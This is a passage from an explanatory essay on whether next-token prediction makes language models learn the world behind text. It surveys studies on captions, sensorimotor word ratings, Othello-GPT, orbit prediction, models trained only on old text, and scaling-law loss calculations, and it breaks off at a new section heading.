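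They then tested models on spatial relations, counting, negation, and telling before from after. Open models that hadn't been deliberately trained on these skills scored an average of 54 percentage points below people. Larger models, more images, and captions translated from other languages didn't solve the problem. Giving caption writers better instructions helped more. For the same photographs, the instructions used for two newer datasets produced two to three times as many mentions of number and position, and models did better where their training data contained more of this information.

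Captions are an extreme case of leaving things out, because the reader can see the picture. A novelist or a witness in court has to say where people were standing. So the experiment is good evidence that scale doesn't make up for information missing from the text, but it doesn't show how much writing in general leaves out.

### Counting a child's bytes

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and now runs a company that builds AI to learn from video, has argued from quantities of data. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* gives the figures he used in 2024:

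- A large training collection has about 10^13 tokens. At 2 bytes each, that is 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day.
- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.76 × 10^7 seconds. If the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, the child has received 1.15 × 10^15 bytes through the eyes.

By this estimate, the child has received 58 times as much data as the model. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the real world, not from language.

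By 2026 he was using different numbers. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he put all the text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes and the child's visual input at about the same, so the 58-fold gap had gone. Spread over 16,000 hours, 10^14 bytes is only 1.7 megabytes a second, less than a tenth of his earlier rate. Other estimates for the optic nerve run from about 1 to 10 megabits a second, and a megabit is an eighth of a megabyte. The choice of rate decides the result, as a comparison with the 15.5 trillion tokens used to train Kimi K2 (3.1 × 10^13 bytes, at 2 bytes each) makes clear:

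| Assumed rate of the optic nerve | Bytes seen by age four | Compared with K2's training text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 megabytes a second | 1.15 × 10^15 | 37 times as much |
| 10 megabits a second | 7.2 × 10^13 | 2.3 times as much |
| 1 megabit a second | 7.2 × 10^12 | less than a quarter |

Even an agreed rate would leave most of the question open, because a count of bytes ignores what they are about. A baby who looks at the same nursery wall for hours takes in many bytes but learns very little. A child born blind receives none of the visual data LeCun counts, yet still learns to keep promises, take offence and tell jokes.

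Sight and sound aren't always enough either. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. They also cite experiments in which infants from English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds through brief sessions with a live speaker, but not through television or radio. The children who didn't learn lacked a person who responded to them.

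LeCun's argument is stronger when he talks about acting on the world. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes how infants of about eight months throw one toy after another from a high chair and watch it fall. By ten months they have learned that everything falls, and a helium balloon fascinates them. An infant can choose the next experiment, while a model in pretraining gets only the results that people thought worth writing down.

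People also need relatively little language, which suggests that they learn a great deal from other sources. Frank (2023) estimates that a 20-year-old has met between 30 million and 400 million words, though constant readers may have met more. K2's training text, at about three-quarters of a word per token, had roughly 30,000 to 400,000 times as many. According to Frank, models trained on human quantities of text produce incoherent autocomplete at best. But this comparison concerns how efficiently people learn, not whether trillions of words contain what a child gets from other sources.

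### Perception at second hand

Text contains a good deal about what people see, because what they see affects what they write. Writers often call things reddish orange and hardly ever reddish green, so the way people use colour words carries information about which colours look alike. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues that recovered some of the structure of perceived colour from text alone. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) cites similar findings about the adjectives people associate with colours.

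*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people born blind or with very limited sight understood colour concepts much as sighted people do. They can't have learned this by looking, so they most likely learned it from talk.

Writing also records more than any one person experiences. One person might know two or three marriages closely, but a large collection of text includes millions of letters, diaries, novels and court judgments about marriage, written over centuries. These often describe what people were thinking, which a camera in their homes would not have recorded. A model trained on text may well have better evidence about the rules that govern promises, debts or grief than a child gets from seeing. But that evidence comes from people who write, which makes it harder to predict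 the opinions of groups who write little.

### Comparing models with people, word by word

Xu and colleagues measured how much knowledge of perception gets into text by comparing people's ratings of 4,442 English words with ratings from four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Of the 18 rating scales, seven were general, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, including sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body. Because the models kept replying that they had no body, the researchers changed "you" in the questions to "human beings".

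The researchers then compared two kinds of agreement, that between a model and one person and that between one person and another. With four models, the seven general scales gave 28 comparisons. The last column counts those with no credible evidence that the model agreed with people less than they agreed with each other:

| Scales | Comparisons | Model matched a person |
|---|---|---|
| General | 28 | 16 |
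| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six matches in the last two rows. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), gives correlations between the models' average ratings and people's. A correlation of 1 means a model put the words in the same order as people did, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. For pleasantness, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both above 0.90. For movements of the foot and leg, GPT-3.5 reached 0.38 and GPT-4 0.58.

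GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, and the other two models only from text. The correlation on the visual scale rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. GPT-4 generally gained most on the scales most closely related to sight. How closely a scale related to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, and 26% for Google's pair. Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that images had helped.

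They probably helped, but the comparison can't show how much, because OpenAI hasn't published how else the two models differ. According to the 2025 paper, DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, performed about as well as GPT-4. DeepSeek trained it on text alone, so better training on text may explain much of the improvement.

Chlapanis and colleagues tested 21 newer models in 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales that ranged from colour and taste to morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with an estimated 0.87 between two groups of people. Larger models generally did better. The two smaller models that the researchers examined most closely were still weakest on the sensory scales.

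The result was very different in a freer task, where models listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories (senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social life, and mere verbal association) and checked whether models and people favoured the same categories for the same nouns. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models did no better. All the models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. The human answers came from a German study, so translation might have lowered the agreement, but a second experiment with different words and categories found almost the same gap, 0.37 against 0.92.

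On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human level when rating and 32% when listing. So the models had learned much more about how people experience these concepts than their lists showed, and the poor lists are weak evidence that text lacks the information. Training after pretraining seems partly responsible for the gap, since base models were moderately closer to people. Training on images didn't close it.

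*Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes another sign that ratings can understate what a model has learned. Further training on a sample of human ratings substantially improved models' performance on the sensory and movement scales. If the improvement extends to words outside the sample, the models must already have contained most of the information about those words, because the sample didn't include it.

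All of these tests measure knowledge about perception. A model that matched every human rating for "flower" would know how strongly people associate flowers with smell without ever having smelled one. That knowledge is usually enough to predict what somebody will do with a bunch of flowers, but it is less likely to be enough for arranging them.

### What more tokens can add

More text gives a model more chances to learn things that people rarely write down. A fact that turns up once in a trillion words might turn up a dozen times in a collection the size of K2's.

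More text of the same kind doesn't correct a bias. Ten times as much web writing would contain about ten times as many mentions of both lateness and punctuality, so the ratio would still be about 15 to 1. Correcting the bias takes a different kind of text, such as attendance records. Rephrasing existing text, as Moonshot did for K2, doesn't help either, because it adds tokens but no new observations of the world.

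People can fill some gaps deliberately. According to Kamath and colleagues, researchers dealt with the lack of common sense in earlier language models by building large collections of obvious facts. Kamath and colleagues did something similar for images with their caption instructions. Video could fill other gaps, though it is harder to learn from because nobody can list every possible next frame of a film, whereas text tokens come from a fixed list. LeCun's approach is to have a network predict a simplified description of what comes next and ignore details it could never get right, such as the path of each droplet in a splash.

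All this requires collecting new data, which is possible only for the present and the future. Nobody in 1700 recorded how long people paused before an apology, or what their neighbours took the pause to mean, so we could not learn either from more text of that period.

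## Whether predicting text well requires a model of what produced it

The third premise is that a good enough predictor of text must learn some of what the text records about how people live. The argument needs this premise because a model could perhaps predict the text without learning any of that.

Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known version of the argument in 2023, in a public conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. He described a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and many clues, in which the text stops on the last page just before the detective names the murderer. He argued that predicting the next word requires working out who did it. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* quotes a more general claim from another of his interviews that year, that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying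 reality that led to the creation of that token". He applied this to people too, and thought a predictor could deduce the thoughts, feelings and ideas that lead them to behave as they do.

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book on the dangers of AI, describes a student interviewing a physics professor who thinks silently about a question before answering. The transcript contains only the question and the answer, so it leaves out the thinking that produced the answer. To predict a new answer the first time it appeared, a model would have to work out how the professor understood the question, what the professor knew and how they would apply it. It would therefore have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

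Something like this happens on a small scale. In 2017 Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was also unusually good at classifying reviews as positive or negative, although Radford had not set it that task. Angry and happy customers write different things, so keeping track of the reviewer's attitude improved the predictions.

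The detective novel is a harder example, because the murderer's name is one word in a whole book. With six suspects, a model that has followed none of the clues can give each a probability of 1/6, for a loss of 2.6 bits on the name. A model that has solved the murder will have a loss close to 0. Over a novel of 130,000 tokens, that difference lowers the average loss by 0.00002 bits per token. A model can also get part of this reduction without solving the murder, because the first person the police arrest in a detective novel is rarely guilty, and the training text may well include a review that gives away the ending of a famous one.

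### What each saved bit teaches

Gwern set out the argument at length in 2020, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by following a network through training and describing what it has to learn to reduce its surprise further. The figures are in bits per character:

| Average surprise | What the network has learned by then |
|---|---|
| 8 bits | Nothing, so every character is equally likely |
| About 5 | Some letters are commoner than others, and a space comes every few characters |
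| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how plurals and punctuation work |
| Under 3 | Which words keep company, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Enough word order and grammar for some sentences to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Pronouns and genres, so that a few sentences at a time sound human |
| About 0.7 | The level Gwern gives for people |

What a language model learns early in training lowers its prediction error by whole bits, while what it learns later lowers it by tiny fractions of a bit. Gwern's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A network that doesn't know whether Janelle is a "he" or a "she" can guess with even odds, which adds 1 bit of error at that word. The sentence has 73 characters, so perfect knowledge of pronouns lowers the average error by 0.014 bits per character here, and by less in text with fewer pronouns. But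 every reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Gwern estimates that a mistake such as having someone in a story alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

The rest is mostly difficult material, such as causes, physical common sense, the point an essay is building towards, and the motives of a dozen people scheming against one another at dinner. Gwern writes that the last bits are deepest and concludes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

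Gwern also explains why a network should eventually stop relying on shortcuts. It can memorise some sums sooner than it can learn to add, and it could probably store tens of thousands of them in the space a general method would need. But there are 100 million pairs of numbers below 10,000. As the training text includes more of these sums, a memorised table either fails on new ones or grows unacceptably large, and eventually addition becomes the simplest way to predict them.

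Gwern called the argument "logically impeccable" but had never found it convincing before GPT-3. Computer scientists know of several procedures that could solve every problem in principle but would need a computer bigger than the universe, and predicting text might have been just as impractical. Learning the subtle lessons might have required more text than exists. Networks might have had to be unattainably large to learn more than the surface features of text, or they might have needed a different design to learn abstractions. Gwern replied that GPT-3 had apparently worked anyway. This reply addresses the worry that networks would stop improving, but it doesn't establish what they learn as they improve.

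Gwern also asked how anybody could deny understanding to a network that predicted text as well as people do. By the figure in the essay, networks may already do so. Kimi K2's engineers used a loss of 1.5 to compare designs. If that is in nats, it equals 2.2 bits per token, or roughly half a bit per character if a token has about four characters. The comparison is loose, because K2's training text includes program code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose. A network can also beat people on average by knowing more names, dates and stock phrases, yet still do worse where the next word depends on someone's motive.

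### Ideal predictors and real ones

The part of the argument that holds without exception concerns a predictor that cannot be improved. If p stands for the true probabilities of the next token and q for the network's, the loss is a sum of two terms:

loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the irreducible loss, and D(p‖q) is the reducible loss. The reducible loss is never negative, and it is zero only if the network's probabilities are right in every context that occurs. A network with no reducible loss must assign different probabilities to what comes next in two contexts whenever people would continue them differently. If Maria's next letter to Tom depends on whether she forgot her promise or never meant to keep it, and an earlier passage gives a clue, the network must use that clue to predict the letter.

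Real networks still have some reducible loss, and a large error on rare text can add very little to it. Suppose a certain kind of moral dilemma comes up once in every million tokens, and the network needs 10 more bits than necessary to predict it each time. Eliminating that error would lower the loss by only 0.00001 bits per token. Training rewards that improvement, but it equally rewards any other that saves as much, and thousands of partly learned facts may be easier to finish learning.

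The formula also constrains only the network's output. Two networks could compute the same probabilities in quite different ways for every context in the training text, just as "plus" and "quus" are different rules that give the same answer to every sum anyone has done so far. The networks' outputs would differ only in contexts that were not in the training text.

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let him predict its position very accurately. His laws did not explain why planets move that way or help with other problems. Isaac Newton's laws gave the same ellipses and also applied to cannonballs and tides. Kepler's success shows that excellent prediction is possible without the underlying rule, at least up to a point. But planets also pull slightly on one another and stray a little from their ellipses, so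 predicting their positions to the last few decimal places requires a theory of gravity. This supports Gwern's view that the last small gains in prediction require the deepest understanding.

### A board inside a network

Nobody has a list of the true rules of human life, so researchers can't check a language model's account against them. They can make this check in small artificial worlds whose rules are known, and they often use the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs.

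Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves before it. Each token named the square where a player had put a disc. The researchers never showed the network a board or gave it the rules, but its predictions were almost always legal moves.

Li and colleagues then tested whether Othello-GPT represents the board internally. They trained a probe, a second and much smaller network, to guess what was on each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity, and it succeeded. The probe's success shows only that the activity contains this information, so they also altered the activity in the way that the probe associated with turning over a particular disc. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to match the altered board, which shows that it was using an internal record of the board to make them.

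Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a simpler way to read the network's record of the board. The first probes had classified discs as black or white, but the network's activity was much easier to interpret in terms of which discs belonged to the player about to move. Researchers can therefore miss information that a network contains if they look for it in the wrong terms.

Othello-GPT shows that a predictor can learn more than which tokens tend to follow which. However, Othello is almost ideal for producing this result, because the board determines which moves are legal at every turn, it has only 64 squares, and there are far too many games to memorise. By contrast, a promise affects a small part of what people write, and often only long after they made it.

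### A street map with impossible streets

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues examined networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks could produce a route between two points, and nearly every turn was one that a driver could really make.

Vafa and colleagues then worked out a street map that fit all the routes the network produced. The map included streets that don't and couldn't exist, some of them passing over others at angles no city has. This made no difference on ordinary journeys. But when the researchers forced the network off its route, as a closed road would, it often failed to find another way, although a driver who knew the streets would have taken the next turning.

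A faulty map can be good enough for nearly all the journeys people make. Detours were rare in the training data, so the map's errors added very little to the loss, and training put little pressure on the network to correct them.

### Ellipses without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the laws Newton used to explain them. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. A network with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stayed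 where they were.

By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To see whether the network had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it a little further, on a limited number of examples, to output forces instead of positions. This tested what they call its inductive bias, the way it extends a few examples to new cases. If the network already represented masses and distances, it should have needed only a little extra training to get the forces right.

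It did badly. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it produced arrows of the wrong size and direction for the rest. The researchers then gave it 9,000 simulated systems and asked only for the strength of the force. They also supplied two correct values from each test system, so that within a system only the distance still mattered. A computer search for the short formula that best fitted the network's answers, repeated on five samples, gave the following:

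| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| First | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Second | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Third | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Fourth | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Fifth | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these makes physical sense. When the researchers gave a very simple method the same examples along with the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law in all five samples. The examples were therefore enough for a learner that had the right quantities.

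Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if a different law applied to each sample. This may read too much into the formulas, because all five samples came from a single network and a search of this kind always returns some formula, however poor the fit. A safer conclusion is that no short law describes what the network was doing, which still counts against the idea that it had found one.

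A more serious limitation is that the researchers left out the planets' tiny pull on one another, so every simulated planet moved in a perfect ellipse. Kepler's laws were then enough to predict the orbits perfectly, and a network that discovered gravity would have had no lower loss than one that learned only Kepler's laws. In Gwern's terms, discovering gravity would not have saved any last bits. The experiment shows that training for prediction need not teach a network more than prediction requires, but it leaves open what a network would learn if the final improvements depended on the deeper rule.

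The design of the network also matters. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work by Pablo Lemos and others, whose network did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits, but only after they had built Newton's laws of motion into it. The positions of the planets seem to contain enough information for a learner to find the law if it starts with the right assumptions.

The researchers also ran a small test on three large language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Newton's law appears thousands of times in the text these models were trained on. Each model received the path of a planet at 450 points and the strength of the force at ten of them. The instructions mentioned a planet orbiting a sun but did not reveal that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other points were poor, and the formulas fitted to those estimates were simpler than those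 in the table but also wrong. The test covered only five solar systems, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model may be able to state a law in words yet fail to apply it to a column of numbers.

Those models date from 2025. Kagan-Kans describes a newer test in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). Physicists contributed problems that they had solved but never published, each of which would take a leading specialist about a day. GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI in 2026, solved nearly 90% of them. A model can't do this by repeating answers from the web. But current models have had a lot of training besides predicting text, so the result is better evidence of what networks can learn than of what predicting text makes them learn.

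### Enough of the board

Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello, using networks that had trained on 20 million games and chose a legal move more than 99% of the time. They gave each board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and taught a network the labels from 100 examples. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. A network that bases its predictions on the position should give such sequences the same label and usually distinguish between different positions.

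On a scale where 0 is no better than noise and 1 is perfect, the trained GPT-type network scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently. An untrained network of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84, respectively.

The trained network tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained another of their networks to draw the board, it often got the colours of some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board were frequently the same as on the real one. The researchers wrote that it had kept "enough of" the board to determine which moves were legal.

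A further set of results from the same study is more favourable to the networks. The researchers trained them on three new tasks that depend on the whole board. These are the scores of the GPT-type network, with and without earlier training on games:

| Task | Trained on games first | Not trained on games |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs | 95.6% | 75.4% |
| Which half of the board has more black discs | 96.5% | 85.5% |
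| Which colour has more discs along the edges | 99.6% | 96.7% |

The network gained 20 percentage points at counting discs from learning to predict moves, which would be very unlikely if it had learned only a list of legal moves. Together with Li's alterations of the network's internal activity, this gain suggests that the network keeps a partial record of the board, which is most reliable where the next move depends on it.

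The researchers also tried a simpler case, a walker on a line of two to five positions who can step left, step right or stay. All the networks learned to predict only legal steps. But as the line grew longer, they became worse at treating two walks that ended in the same place alike, and the GPT-type network did worse than the other designs. With five positions it scored 0.48, against 0.78 for an older design called an LSTM. Some of these failures may therefore come from one kind of network rather than from prediction itself. This still counts against the third premise, because most language models are based on the kind that did worst.

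### Models that have read only old books

Researchers have begun to test a bold version of Sutskever's claim about the reality behind text by training models only on old writing. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed giving a model everything people had written up to 1911 and testing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

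Asking an ordinary model to pretend that it is 1911 would not work, because its training data includes Einstein's work. Models are also not very good at imitating earlier periods. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports no evidence that prompting leading models to write as people of an earlier time gives convincing results. The only sure way to keep later ideas out is to train a new model from scratch on text that contains no later material.

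This is difficult in practice. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Some later text got in through wrong dates and modern introductions to old books. As a result, talkie learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and picked up some facts about the United Nations. Any apparent discovery by such a model could come from leaked text.

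Most of talkie's knowledge does stop at its 1930 cutoff. Levine and colleagues measured how poorly it predicted short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. Its prediction error rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a similar rise for their own model, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on texts from 1700 to 1913. A modern model's error changed little from one period to another.

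Levine and colleagues tested talkie on computer programming, which did not exist in 1930. They showed it a few short Python programs, asked it to write another, and allowed 100 attempts at each problem. It managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In the most interesting success, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and was asked for the function that decodes it. It copied the original and changed a plus sign to a minus. The researchers took this as a sign that it had some grasp of inverse operations. This is a very small step, but models of this kind improved slowly and steadily on the test as they got larger.

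The results in physics are less encouraging. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to lead it to quantum theory and relativity. He described observations that physicists of the time could have made, and even supplied the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. The model didn't build on this. Most of its answers failed, and they usually imitated the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

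These failures are weak evidence about what a better model could do. The historical models are small, and their training text is poor because it comes from scans of printed pages. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and that simple cleaning raised this to 70%. On a test of elementary science questions, Luo and colleagues' model got 43% right and talkie 56%, compared with 77% for a small modern model, so neither historical model could be expected to discover relativity.

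Using the test against the third premise is also a problem. Physicists produced the physics text of 1911, and almost all of them believed in Newton's theory of gravity. A perfect predictor of their writing would have predicted that they would keep using it. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. These are bad forecasts, but they may fairly reflect what a reader in 1930 would have expected.

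Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that abduction, inventing a theory that would explain the observations, is a more fundamental obstacle. *LLMs can't jump* (2026) distinguishes it from deduction, which draws conclusions from a theory, and induction, which finds patterns in many observations. Many people in AI regard discovery as compression, the search for the shortest program that reproduces the data. Zahavy objects that Einstein had little to compress, because he had hardly any data that required a new theory of gravity. He accepts that a language model could work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions if it were given them, but he argues that it could not have found them.

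General relativity is an extreme example, and the conclusion that language models are structurally incapable of such a step looks too strong. In May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit study, called this real conceptual progress because the AI had introduced small new abstractions. But he pointed out that it had drawn on ideas already in the mathematical literature, and 张 reports that he still does not think AI can infer a general model of the world from sparse data.

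### When accuracy is evidence of a rule

A correct prediction is evidence that a network has learned a rule only if a network without the rule would probably have got it wrong. On an ordinary taxi ride, a driver who knows Manhattan's layout and one who knows only a patchwork of familiar routes both reach the right address, but a closed road can reveal the difference. Similarly, if a model predicts an apology after a broken promise, that proves very little, because apologies follow broken promises in thousands of stories. A better test would invent a society in which promises lapse at sunset unless somebody renews them, then ask whether Maria owes Tom anything on Friday for a promise she made on Thursday that nobody renewed. A model that relied on familiar scenes would probably answer that she does.

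Language models have an important advantage over the network that learned orbits, which had a single task and needed only ellipses. Text draws on the same facts in many different contexts. Gravity matters in passages about tides, ladders, rockets and dropped plates, and promises matter in love letters, contracts, sermons and divorce cases. A separate shortcut for each context would take up a lot of a network's capacity, so a general representation is more likely to be the solution that needs the least capacity.

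But a language model may not learn the underlying rule even under good conditions. Arithmetic has exact, compact rules, and sums occur all over the web, so if predicting text forces a model to learn the rules of any subject, as Gwern argued, it should do so here. Yet Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yaniv Nikankin and others which found that language models solve arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial tricks that together usually give the right answer. The rules of human life, if there are any, are less exact than those of addition, and people seldom check whether others have got them right.

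## How far more parameters and tokens lower the loss

Gwern argued that models learn the deepest lessons in removing the last fractions of a bit of loss, so the argument also needs real models to reach a loss that low. The fourth premise is that they will, given enough parameters and training tokens. It is the easiest of the five to quantify, because the loss falls regularly enough for a short formula to describe it as models and training data grow.

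### The formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the version that most researchers now start from. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different quantities of text, and described the final loss of each one as

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
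- E is the irreducible loss.
- A/N^α is the loss that comes from limited size, because a network with N parameters can't represent every pattern in text. A sets how large this part is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the network grows.
- B/D^β is the loss that comes from limited training text. B and β play the same roles here as A and α.

The last two terms make up the reducible loss. Hoffmann's published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, for a loss in nats per token. Because α and β are well below 1, each improvement takes more additional parameters or tokens than the one before. Halving the size term takes about 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the text term takes about 12 times as many tokens.

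More parameters also can't remove the loss that comes from too little text. According to dynomight's *First principles on AI scaling*, a model limited to GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens could never have matched PaLM, a 2022 Google model, however much computation went into it. Majumdar's *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a stricter limit from theory, in which only the larger of two terms counts, one for too few parameters and one for too little text, so adding parameters to a model that is short of text would barely lower its loss.

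### How the estimates changed

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first well-known scaling laws for language models in 2020. They concluded that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers roughly followed this advice and trained most of the largest models of the next two years on about 300 billion tokens, whether the models had 175 billion or 530 billion parameters.

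Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that model size and training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the computation. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step shifts the parameters. A run ends with a lower loss if the learning rate has come down by the time it stops. Kaplan's team used the same learning-rate schedule for every run and took readings partway through, before the rate had come down, so training on less text looked less effective than it was. Many of their models were also small, with under 100 million parameters.

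To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much computation as training Gopher, an earlier model from the same company with four times the parameters and about a fifth of the training text. Chinchilla did better than both Gopher and a model with 530 billion parameters on a large range of tests.

This result gave developers a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer to train a smaller model for much longer, because it costs less to run. Kimi K2 had 15 training tokens per parameter, but about 475 per active parameter.

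Hoffmann's constants contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of the dots in a chart. The published formula fitted these results badly. One reason was that β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text term by about 13% for a typical training run in the study. The other was that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The published margins of error had been a clue, because margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

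The re-fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The corrected formula puts the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the rule of thumb, whereas Hoffmann's own formula implied about 70.

### A trillion parameters, then ten trillion

Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters and trains on 15.5 trillion tokens, the number used for Kimi K2. With Hoffmann's published constants, N^α is 10^4.08, or about 12,000, so the size term is 406.4/12,000, or 0.034. The text term is 0.083. The two terms add up to a reducible loss of 0.117 nats, and the total loss is 1.81 nats.

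Now multiply both the parameters and the tokens by ten. The size term falls to 0.015 and the text term to 0.044, which halves the reducible loss to 0.059. The total falls by only about 3%, because most of it was irreducible. The other constants give similar or smaller gains:

| Constants | Reducible loss, 1 trillion parameters | Reducible loss, 10 trillion parameters | Fall in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
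| Hoffmann, as published | 0.117 | 0.059 | 3.2% |
| Hoffmann, unrounded | 0.106 | 0.053 | 3.0% |
| Besiroglu | 0.064 | 0.028 | 1.9% |

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the larger model would need 100 times as much computation. The average probability it gives the true next token would rise from 16.4% to 17.4% (geometric mean). Most of that gain would come from the extra text. Using ten times as many parameters with the same text would lower the total loss by 1%, and going from 1 trillion to Hinton's 4.398 trillion parameters would lower it by 0.7%.

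These percentages are small, but they don't show how much a model would learn. A reduction of 0.058 nats per token is about 0.02 bits per character. By Gwern's estimates, that is more than a network's loss falls when it gets the pronouns right in the sentence about Janelle's ice cream, and over 200 times as much as it falls when the network avoids bringing a dead character back to life. A reduction of this size could come from learning a great deal about people, but it could equally come from learning a great many surnames and product codes.

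The example also applies the formula far beyond the data it was fitted to. Hoffmann's largest models had about 16 billion parameters, and the longest runs used about 500 billion tokens. A trillion-parameter model is about 60 times larger than any in the fit, and the example then multiplies its size by ten. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested this kind of extrapolation on Hoffmann's data. The formula described the whole set of runs well, but when the researchers fitted it to the runs that used less computation and predicted the ones that used more, the errors grew with the gap in computation.

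Hoffmann's models also used all their parameters for every token, while today's trillion-parameter models use only some of them. The formula gives K2 a reducible loss of 0.12 if we count all its parameters and 0.19 if we count only the active ones. The right figure is probably somewhere between, but we can't work out where from the formula.

### Where the floor lies

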